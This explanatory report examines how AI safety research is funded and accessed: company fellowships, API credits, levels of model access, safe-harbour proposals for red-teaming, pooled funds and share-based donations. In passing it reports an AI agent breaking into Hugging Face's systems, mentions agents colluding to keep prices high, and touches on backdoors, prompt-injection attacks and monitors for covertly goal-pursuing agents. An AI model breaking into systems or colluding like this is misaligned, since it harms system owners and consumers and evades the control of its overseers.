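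Some Google DeepMind researchers also mentor fellows in programmes run by other organisations. Pivotal's nine-week programme of mentored AI safety research in London offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 (about £670 to £890 a week), plus £2,000 for accommodation, help with travel and at least £2,500 for computing. Anthropic's 2026 stipend in Britain was roughly three times as much, at £2,310 a week. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months.

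### Training or recruitment

Anthropic hires a large share of its fellows. Over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time, which would have been only five to seven people if the cohort was as small as planned. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, though some may have declined. Rumage put the share receiving offers at between 25% and 50%.

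Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. This latest figure is the most informative because it covers far more people than the first cohort's and counts only safety jobs. It represents perhaps 50 to 70 people, depending on how many of the 200 fellows had finished by then.

On a favourable reading, Anthropic's fellows are newly trained safety researchers. The company designed the programme for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Most fellows do not go on to work at Anthropic. The company says it has helped many of these find full-time safety jobs elsewhere, but it gives no number.

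Anthropic also appears to use the programme to recruit. At the launch, it told applicants that doing well might show they were a good fit for the company, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. In the January 2026 advertisement, it listed as one sign of a suitable candidate that they "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", which would be irrelevant if the programme were meant only to strengthen independent research.

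Both readings can be true, and which matters more depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. If a software engineer at a bank becomes a fellow and then joins Anthropic's safety staff, the field gains a researcher without any independent group losing one. If the fellow is instead a doctoral student who would have gone to METR, independent evaluation loses a researcher to Anthropic. Another fellow might have got a job at Anthropic anyway, in which case the fellowship mainly gave the company more time to assess them before hiring.

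Anthropic has not published what its fellows did before they joined, but judging by the people it seeks, the bank engineer seems more typical than the METR recruit. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the USC Viterbi engineering school, recommends the programme to students who are about to graduate, few of whom will already have been doing independent safety research. The programme probably takes fewer people out of independent organisations than critics might fear. It has more influence over where newcomers go first, and a nonprofit that can pay only a third as much will struggle to compete for them.

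Constellation's record suggests that newcomers can spread across more employers when a developer does not run the programme. Over 80% of the first cohort of Astra, Constellation's own five-month fellowship, now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include METR, the nonprofit Redwood Research and government institutes in the United States and Britain, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, Constellation does not say how many went to each, and the three companies may have taken most of them.

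Anthropic is now trying to attract more senior people in a similar way. Its Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and experienced engineers. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but most of its own full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco. Universities could lose more from the Residency than from the fellowships, because a professor who takes a full-time job at Anthropic may no longer train students and can no longer assess the company's models as an outsider.

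Many of Anthropic's fellows probably begin the program hoping for a job at the company. That hope can affect their research even if Anthropic never hires them, just as the hope of another grant can. A fellow who wants an offer has a reason to choose the project the mentor likes best and to avoid one that might embarrass the company.

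## Free model use and special access for researchers

An OpenAI grant of API credits is worth at most $1,000, about what one of Anthropic's safety fellows can spend on computing in two days. But unlike a fellowship, credits let researchers stay where they are and study a question of their own. Some established evaluators, including METR, also use free tokens from developers.

### The credit schemes

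OpenAI's Researcher Access Program accepts people with an active post at a university or research organisation, as well as nonprofits that do research. OpenAI is especially interested in early-stage researchers with little money. Credits arrive four to six weeks after each quarterly review, so someone who applies just after a review could wait four months. By then, the model they wanted to test may no longer be the latest.

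The Gemini Academic Program, described in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, is similar. Google reviews applications monthly, lets recipients send requests at a higher rate than usual, and can remove their credits at its discretion. Safety is a small part of the programme, appearing as one example within one of five preferred research areas. Diyi Yang, a Stanford researcher whom Google quotes, has tested whether pop-up windows distract Gemini when it operates a computer. Anthropic gives credits to outside safety researchers through its External Researcher Access Program.

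Microsoft used to run a more generous scheme, *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023), which offered academics up to $20,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft promised decisions within ten days of the deadline, but winners had only about four months to spend the credits. Its successor, *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*, is closer to a research collaboration, with 12 university projects each paired with a Microsoft researcher. Judging by their titles, at least five are about safety or risk, including one led by Yang on the dangers of AI agents working together.

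Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller company, offers the largest credit grants specifically for safety. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Companies give away far more for science in general than for safety research. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to its advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to support up to three scientific projects with as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits. One award of that size would pay for 3,500 of OpenAI's largest credit grants.

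### What $1,000 buys

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists OpenAI's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices.

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a model answers differently when a prompt looks like a test. The group writes 200 scenarios, each in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and runs every version 20 times, for a total of 8,000 runs. If each run uses 5,000 tokens of input, which cost 4 cents, and 2,000 tokens of output, which cost 8 cents, the experiment costs $960. One OpenAI grant just covers that.

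Testing an AI agent, which carries out a long task step by step, costs much more. The table assumes a task of 50 steps that begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions. At each step the model rereads everything that came before, writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and then receives 1,000 tokens of results. Caching makes the rereading cheaper, because OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text and then 40 cents per million when the model reads it again.

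| Type of run on GPT-6.2 Astra | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, standard price | $0.12 | 8,333 |
| Single answer, batch price | $0.06 | 16,667 |
| 50-step task without caching | $23.60 | 42 |
| 50-step task with caching | $4.07 | 245 |

A few hundred runs are enough to study something an agent does often, but not rare failures, which may matter most in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Even with 8,333 single answers, a researcher would have a 43% chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 runs, which cost $3,600 at the standard price.

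The grant probably costs OpenAI much less than $1,000. OpenAI does not disclose what it spends to run its models, but it charges half price for batch jobs, which customers agree to wait for. Anthropic offered the same discount in its September 2026 price list. If OpenAI at least breaks even on batch jobs, $1,000 of credits costs it no more than about $500 in computing. Credits that expire unused cost it nothing. The cost could be higher at busy times, when a researcher's requests may take capacity from paying customers.

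API credits cover only the issuing company's models, so a researcher who wants to compare GPT, Claude and Gemini has to win three separate grants or find other funding. Cloud credits can be more flexible. Microsoft's 2023 awards, for example, covered both OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Each company therefore has some influence over which models academics study through how many credits it gives them.

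Researchers depended on companies' models before these schemes existed. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology and found that 87 used a pre-trained model. Nearly all such models came from industry. They stress that this does not prove companies had captured the field, since researchers may have chosen the best tools available.

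### Levels of access

Some questions can't be answered through the public interface, however many credits a researcher has. The table lists six types of access, drawing on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What researchers can do | Questions they can study |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read answers | How the product behaves for its users, and whether its safeguards resist known attacks |
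| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own data | Whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed, and how easily further training removes safeguards |
| A model without safety training | Get answers that the public version would refuse to give | The most serious harm the model could help with |
| Internal reasoning | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Whether a poor result reflects inability or a refusal |
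| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | What happens inside the model when it lies, and whether it has abilities that prompts do not reveal |
| Company records | Check training data, internal tests and details of safeguards | Whether the company's safety claims are accurate, and what its own tests missed |

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that outsiders cannot assess a model rigorously just by prompting it and reading its answers. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses. Prompting had also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Tests that alter a model's internals have since strengthened the argument by uncovering dangerous abilities that prompting missed.

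Some deeper access would also save money. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. A researcher who can see those probabilities can often estimate directly how likely a short answer is, instead of running the model thousands of times and counting how often the answer appears. But the probabilities can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design, so companies have a legitimate reason to withhold them. A company can reduce the risk by letting researchers work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

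Evaluators' time with a model also matters. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that most evaluations need at least 20 working days. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give a few evaluators the same access as employees, so access for those evaluators may soon improve.

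Ordinary researchers have lost some access. In May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-service fine-tuning platform to organisations that had not used it before, so new research groups can no longer use it to test how further training affects OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra does not support fine-tuning at all.

Stricter safeguards can also make results harder to interpret. When biology or cybersecurity filters flag a question to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's apps usually pass it to an older, less capable model. A researcher who overlooks this could attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5.2. Security teams and life scientists can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards, but these programmes are for people whose work the filters obstruct, so a researcher studying deception or bias may not qualify. OpenAI has warned that GPT-6.2's cyber safeguards may constrain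 some vulnerability research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

### How safety tests can break the rules

To find out whether a model will help with something harmful, a researcher usually has to ask it to. Companies' terms of service often forbid this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on getting around safeguards. These rules exist to stop criminals, but most made no clear exception for good-faith testing.

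A company's simplest response is to suspend the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. One case is public because it involved a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. A suspension can harm an academic much more, because other projects may depend on the same account.

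Researchers could also face legal claims. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them when someone bypasses technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to tricking an AI model with a prompt. No AI developer is known to have sued a safety researcher under either law. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking, which could discourage researchers from running similar tests.

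Fear of these consequences may have changed what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or sharing findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It may understate the problem, since the conversations left out people who had given up on such research. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

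Developers' usage rules are still broad. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that all five restrict abuse of their platforms, often including attempts to get past safeguards. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive. OpenAI tells recipients of its research credits that its usage policies still apply to them.

### The safe harbour proposal

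Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. Those rules usually require researchers to keep a flaw confidential for a set period, often 90 days, so that the company can fix it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend such a researcher's account, and to restore it if it is suspended by mistake.

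The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in the protections they already offered to security researchers. Longpre and colleagues wanted good faith to be judged by whether the researcher had followed published rules. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers for access, partly because many people believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. Companies could still act against criminals, and researchers would still have to obey criminal law.

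No frontier developer is known to have adopted both promises in full. OpenAI has probably come closest. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing legal protection to "academic model safety research", though the scope of that phrase was unclear. It also has an appeals process for suspended accounts. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

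In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. Customers that do so promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted these standard terms.

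CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that the leading developers have generally preferred to keep more control. OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network and decides which of them to use. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find, but requires them to notify the company first and to do no more than is necessary to prove that a flaw exists. The second requirement is reasonable for a break-in to a computer system but fits less well with safety research, where a single bad answer proves little and the researcher may need thousands more answers to measure how often it happens.

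OpenAI (2026) invites some of this work through a Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, which rewards people who report safety problems in its products. The programme covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent, but only if they succeed at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though a criminal could try it on more people. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs invitation-based campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

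### When open-weight models are enough

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own hardware. They then have no company account to lose, and the developer cannot see their prompts or withdraw the version they are studying. They can also fine-tune the model and examine its internal calculations. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much of the outside research on safeguards used Llama 2 for this reason.

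A security incident in July 2026 showed the practical value of this independence. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its own internal research models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

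Open weights can still come with conditions from the developer. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Researchers who download the weights also don't get the training data or the company's internal test results. Large models need expensive hardware, so a group with no money may still have to ask a company for computing power.

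The Thinking Machines grants help with that last problem. The company wants research on safeguards that survive further training, on filtering hazardous material out of training data, and on the most harm a released model could do. It also says that negative results could be useful, such as proof that some kinds of safeguard cannot last. Thinking Machines has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it has a commercial interest in whether researchers conclude that such releases are safe. But the grants suit independent work unusually well, because other researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model without the company's permission.

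Many research questions are about a particular closed product, and researchers can't answer them well by studying an open model. Research on Inkling may show how fine-tuning weakens safeguards in general, but not how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager or whether Claude behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers need access to ChatGPT or Claude to answer those questions, and OpenAI or Anthropic sets the terms of that access.

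## Pooled funds and who controls them

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and an administrator chooses the grants. A researcher who publishes something that embarrasses one company therefore doesn't depend on that company alone for the next grant. Competing donors also have different interests. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to protect Anthropic's models from a critical study.

Pooling offers less protection when the donors want the same thing. AI companies might all prefer research on how criminals misuse models to research on whether companies release models too quickly. They could act on that preference by agreeing on the fund's scope when they set it up, without ever discussing individual applications. Donors also decide whether to give again when the money runs out, and they may choose the administrator, who often chooses the reviewers. Other industries have faced the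 same problem. US carmakers and the federal government, for instance, jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four charitable donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They announced more than $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million. The Forum has not disclosed how much each donor gave. OpenAI's nonprofit paid $1 million in 2024, a twelfth of the total, but OpenAI may have given more at other times.

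The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024, the first grants went to researchers the fund had invited to apply. They could study only models that companies had already deployed. Few outsiders had access to anything else, so the restriction may have ruled out little research at the time. But it meant the fund could not pay for an independent study of a model before its release, when the findings could still affect the decision to release it. An outside administrator therefore did not guarantee open competition or a wide scope.

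The first round paid $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000. In November 2024 the fund gave an update on these grants and announced an upcoming funding opportunity. It then invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images and other media made by AI).

The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund from Meridian in 2025, before the fund had announced any winners, and awarded more than $5.2 million in November. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published the following month, names 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant had risen to about $470,000, but applicants had waited roughly a year. By then, the developers had released newer models than those available when the applicants wrote their proposals.

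### What the grantees produced

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. It contains 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about methods that could be used in both medicine and weapons development. A model that has only memorised textbooks should do worse on these questions than on ordinary biology exams, because people usually learn to troubleshoot experiments by doing them.

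SecureBio's test is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The fund's corporate donors benefit directly from the test, since they need to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the fund's money therefore pays for tools the companies would otherwise have to build or buy, though that doesn't make the test biased.

Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help with bacterial weapons. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that the work was complete but that the prompts and related papers could not be released until a review had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. The Forum was still waiting for that review six months later. Caution is reasonable for questions about biological weapons, but the fund had promised at the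 start to make research outcomes public, and the Forum has not said who is conducting the review.

The Forum described a clearer procedure for a laboratory study it is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. The study compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet as they attempt a multi-step biological procedure. An independent board of experts in biosafety and national security will review the results and decide when to release them. This protects the study from companies that might dislike the results, provided they don't control who sits on the board.

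### An industry body takes over

The Forum manages the fund, and the companies that gave much of the money oversee the Forum. Its annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four have job titles in policy or global affairs. The board includes no university scientists and nobody from the fund's charitable donors. The board may leave the choice of grants to the Forum's staff or to outside reviewers, but the Forum describes the selection only as "rigorous" and has not named the people who made it.

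The takeover could also have advantages. The AI Safety Fund cited the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as a benefit in a notice about the change, a copy of which is available on an unrelated website. The Forum probably knows better than Meridian which tests the companies lack and which results they would use. But relying on this knowledge makes a fund more likely to support research that companies already want, and less likely to support research on problems they have missed or would rather ignore.

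The second round is weak evidence about how the Forum will use its control, because the fund had chosen the topics and called for proposals while Meridian was still in charge. Some of the winning projects could embarrass the donors. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and a group at the University of Illinois is assessing how dangerous agents could be in cyberattacks. Others are more obviously useful to defenders, such as a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect proteins designed to imitate dangerous ones.

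The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. The Forum's executive director says over $10 million has already been allocated, which may include other research the Forum has funded directly, so the remainder could be under $2 million. The Forum plans to spend it on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". These grants will be more informative than the earlier ones because the Forum, an industry body, will now decide what counts as a bottleneck. It has not announced another open round.

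### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is run by the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, so the companies that fund the project do not oversee its administrator. The project launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million (about $36 million) by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

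OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) made up nearly half of the new money and about 21% of the £27 million total. The other companies' contributions are not public. At the launch, the trade publication DIGIT reported that the project would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If these credits count towards the total and came mostly from Amazon, the companies' combined share would be closer to 40%.

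The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how the institute planned to choose which proposals to fund. Its own researchers would judge short applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. Each shortlisted team would then spend about three weeks improving its proposal with one of those researchers, who could not sit on the final panel. That panel would make recommendations to a selection board, which would make the final decision.

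The separation matters because someone who has spent three weeks improving a proposal may want it to win. The early stage looks less thorough. The institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the institute planned to announce the shortlist by 18 September, so reviewers would have had to handle about 100 a day. They shortlisted 101 proposals, and 60 projects eventually won funding. Shortlisted proposals therefore had a better than even chance, and most rejections came after the quickest review.

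### OpenAI's influence on the project

The timing supports OpenAI's statement that its gift does not influence how the institute selects projects. The institute had published its research priorities and closed applications months before OpenAI announced the money in February 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant, which further separates OpenAI from the researchers somewhat. At the average award of about £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for 12 more projects.

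But the project's rules allow some funders more influence than they would have in a fully pooled fund. Certain funders may score applications by their own methods in addition to the common criteria. Each award is an agreement between a host institution and the funder or funders paying for it, and limits on publication can vary by funder. The project also includes venture capital investors, who may take a stake in a company instead of making a grant and may want to keep commercially sensitive results private. These rules don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has influenced a funded project, but applicants need to know which funder is paying, even though the institute runs the competition.

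The UK AI Security Institute also has a board of expert advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists seven of them. One is Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, which is not among the donors. Another is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024.

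The most visible conflict of interest involves an adviser rather than a company donor. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who advises the project. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest when reviewing applications, and there is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision. It may also be difficult to recruit expert advisers in such a small field without conflicts like this. But replacing company staff with independent experts does not remove conflicts of interest, because the experts and their colleagues often need the money too.

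### What the Alignment Project supports

LawZero is using its grant to develop a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals.

Some of the other projects are further from what AI companies usually do. A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of the team's ideas is to control what a system remembers, since developers can make an AI forget things in ways an employer can't make a person forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Current methods can produce good models, but researchers struggle to predict which of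 many possible solutions training will reach.

This is the kind of exploratory work that OpenAI said outsiders were well placed to do. It also helps explain why pooling can suit a company. OpenAI would probably find it hard to justify hiring a team of economists to study artificial forgetting, but it can pay a fifth of the cost of many such projects and use whatever works. Under the institute's rules, researchers own their results, but the project gets a free licence that it can pass on to others, potentially including its donors.

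Most results are still to come. The institute recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so some could run into 2028.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said it would open applications for another funding round that summer. By August, it instead said on its web page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

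A lack of money is one possible explanation. The institute reports awarding over £27 million in the first round, about as much as the project had raised, so another round of that size would have needed new contributions. It is not known whether the institute asked the companies for more or whether any refused.

The institute was also losing staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a new nonprofit for alignment research. Several members of the alignment team, which ran the project, joined him. OpenAI's Fast Grants did not continue after the people who designed them left. Together, these cases suggest that a grant programme can depend heavily on a few specialists, even when a government runs it.

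### The multi-agent call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents. The others were Google.org (Google's charitable arm), Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. The funders are concerned that agents belonging to different owners could cause harm together even if each seems safe alone. For example, AI sales agents from several companies might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

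Researchers can apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The $10 million budget would cover only ten grants of the maximum size. Google DeepMind expected to announce the winners in the autumn, but no awards were publicly known by early December.

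This is more a joint call for proposals than a true pooled fund. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications and the funders consider them together, but one or more of them pays for each chosen project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* warns applicants that whoever pays may add its own limitations. If Google DeepMind funds a project alone, the researcher may be in much the same position as someone with an ordinary company grant, although other funders will have been able to assess the proposal.

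Google DeepMind also helped shape the scope. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* credits three papers with inspiring the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen the systems agents already use to communicate, because they think trying to replace well-established ones is less likely to succeed. The only example they name, A2A, originated at Google. Finding its weaknesses would benefit the public, but it would also improve technology that Google has a commercial interest in.

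Two rules help keep the call from subsidizing product development. For-profit companies cannot lead projects, and reviewers must ask whether companies would be likely to solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. A proposal to make a company's agents better at negotiating should fail that test. A proposal to detect secret cooperation between agents from different companies might pass, because no single company would gain all the benefits of solving it.

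Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants and decides on each new payment partly from the team's reports. It can pay more in advance if, for instance, a university must have several years of money before it can hire someone. Otherwise, a team that wants to change direction after an unexpected result has to consider how the funder will react. Yearly payments give Schmidt Sciences more influence over a project than a donor has after making a single payment, though they also help it avoid funding work that has stalled.

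### Comparing the three

The table compares the funders' published arrangements.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | About $12 million | Over £27 million | Up to $10 million |
| Companies' share | Not disclosed; at least $1 million from OpenAI | At least 21%, from OpenAI alone | Not disclosed |
| Who selects | Meridian ran the first round; the Forum has managed the fund since 2025 | A selection board, advised by an independent panel | The funders together |
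| Speed | About a year from the second call to the awards | About two months planned from deadline to decision; five months to the public announcement | Deadline in August 2026; no awards known by early December |
| Size of grant | About $330,000 on average in round one and $470,000 in round two | £50,000 to £1 million; about £450,000 on average | Up to $1 million |
| Reporting | Not disclosed | Usually monthly calls, with milestone reports and a final report | Yearly reports on progress and spending for Schmidt Sciences' awards |

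Companies probably have the least control over the Alignment Project, despite giving it at least a fifth of its money. A government institute runs the competition, and no company is known to have a vote on the winners. Researchers must do much more paperwork than OpenAI's Fast Grants required. The institute usually pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so a small nonprofit may need savings to take part.

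The other two are harder to rank. Google DeepMind directly helps assess applications to the multi-agent call, but it shares the decision with a government agency and two charities. The Forum may keep its members away from individual grants in the AI Safety Fund, but every member of its board works for an AI developer. The Forum could easily make the fund considerably more independent by naming its reviewers and giving outsiders the final decision.

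The three also depend on some of the same donors. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each given to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences supports all three. Schmidt Sciences is also linked to Google through its co-founder, Eric Schmidt, although that does not make the charity part of Google. A researcher whose work displeases one donor can still apply elsewhere, but has fewer independent options than a reader might expect from the long lists of backers.

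Donors could give up some of their remaining influence by committing money for several rounds in advance. An administrator could then fund a study the donors dislike without worrying that they might withhold their next contribution. No company is known to have made such a commitment to any of the three funds.

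## Donations that come from AI company shares

Shares in AI companies could eventually pay for far more safety research than all the grants, fellowships and pooled funds described so far. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values three sets of Anthropic shares meant for charity at about $144 billion, based on the closing price on 23 November 2026: those in the company's own fund, those its employees have pledged, and those the company will add to match the pledges. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would be about 70 times what OpenAI has promised through its six grant programmes since 2023. But most of the money has not yet reached any charity, and nobody has said how much of it will go to safety research.

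### How a share becomes a grant

Suppose an engineer who joined Anthropic early has pledged 1,000 shares to charity. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three for one, so it adds 3,000. Figures in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) imply a price of about $59 a share in the company's last private funding round, which made the 4,000 shares worth about $235,000. On 18 November Anthropic set a price of $83 a share for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. This raised the value of the same 4,000 shares by about 41%, to $332,000.

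A safety nonprofit can't spend any of this yet. A lockup prevents most holders from selling for up to 180 days after the offering, and it could last until mid-May 2027. After that, the engineer might move the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity sells the shares, and the engineer recommends, say, $50,000 for a group that tests AI models. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could sit in the account for years. Once the charity has sold the shares, the amount no longer depends on Anthropic's share price.

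Money from shares can also reach researchers through founders, early investors, a fund the company owns or, in OpenAI's case, a nonprofit that owns part of the company.

| Route | Who chooses the recipients | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees, with matching | Each employee | An estimated $23 billion pledged and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share; most cannot move until spring 2027 |
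| Anthropic's founders | Each founder | $112 billion at the IPO price; not legally binding |
| Investors' foundations | Usually the foundation's staff | Already making grants; shareholdings often unclear |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not disclosed | 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November; no timetable for spending it |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | 26% of OpenAI; at least $1 billion of spending planned over a year |

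Matching in shares lets Anthropic keep its cash for computing but slightly reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors about a non-cash expense for charity. The $53 billion estimate, which Canelakes takes from TechCrunch, represents about 560 million shares, or 3.3% of the company.

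### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

About half of the $144 billion belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, made the 5% stake subject to stockholder approval. EconoTimes reported that the company was still seeking that approval three days later.

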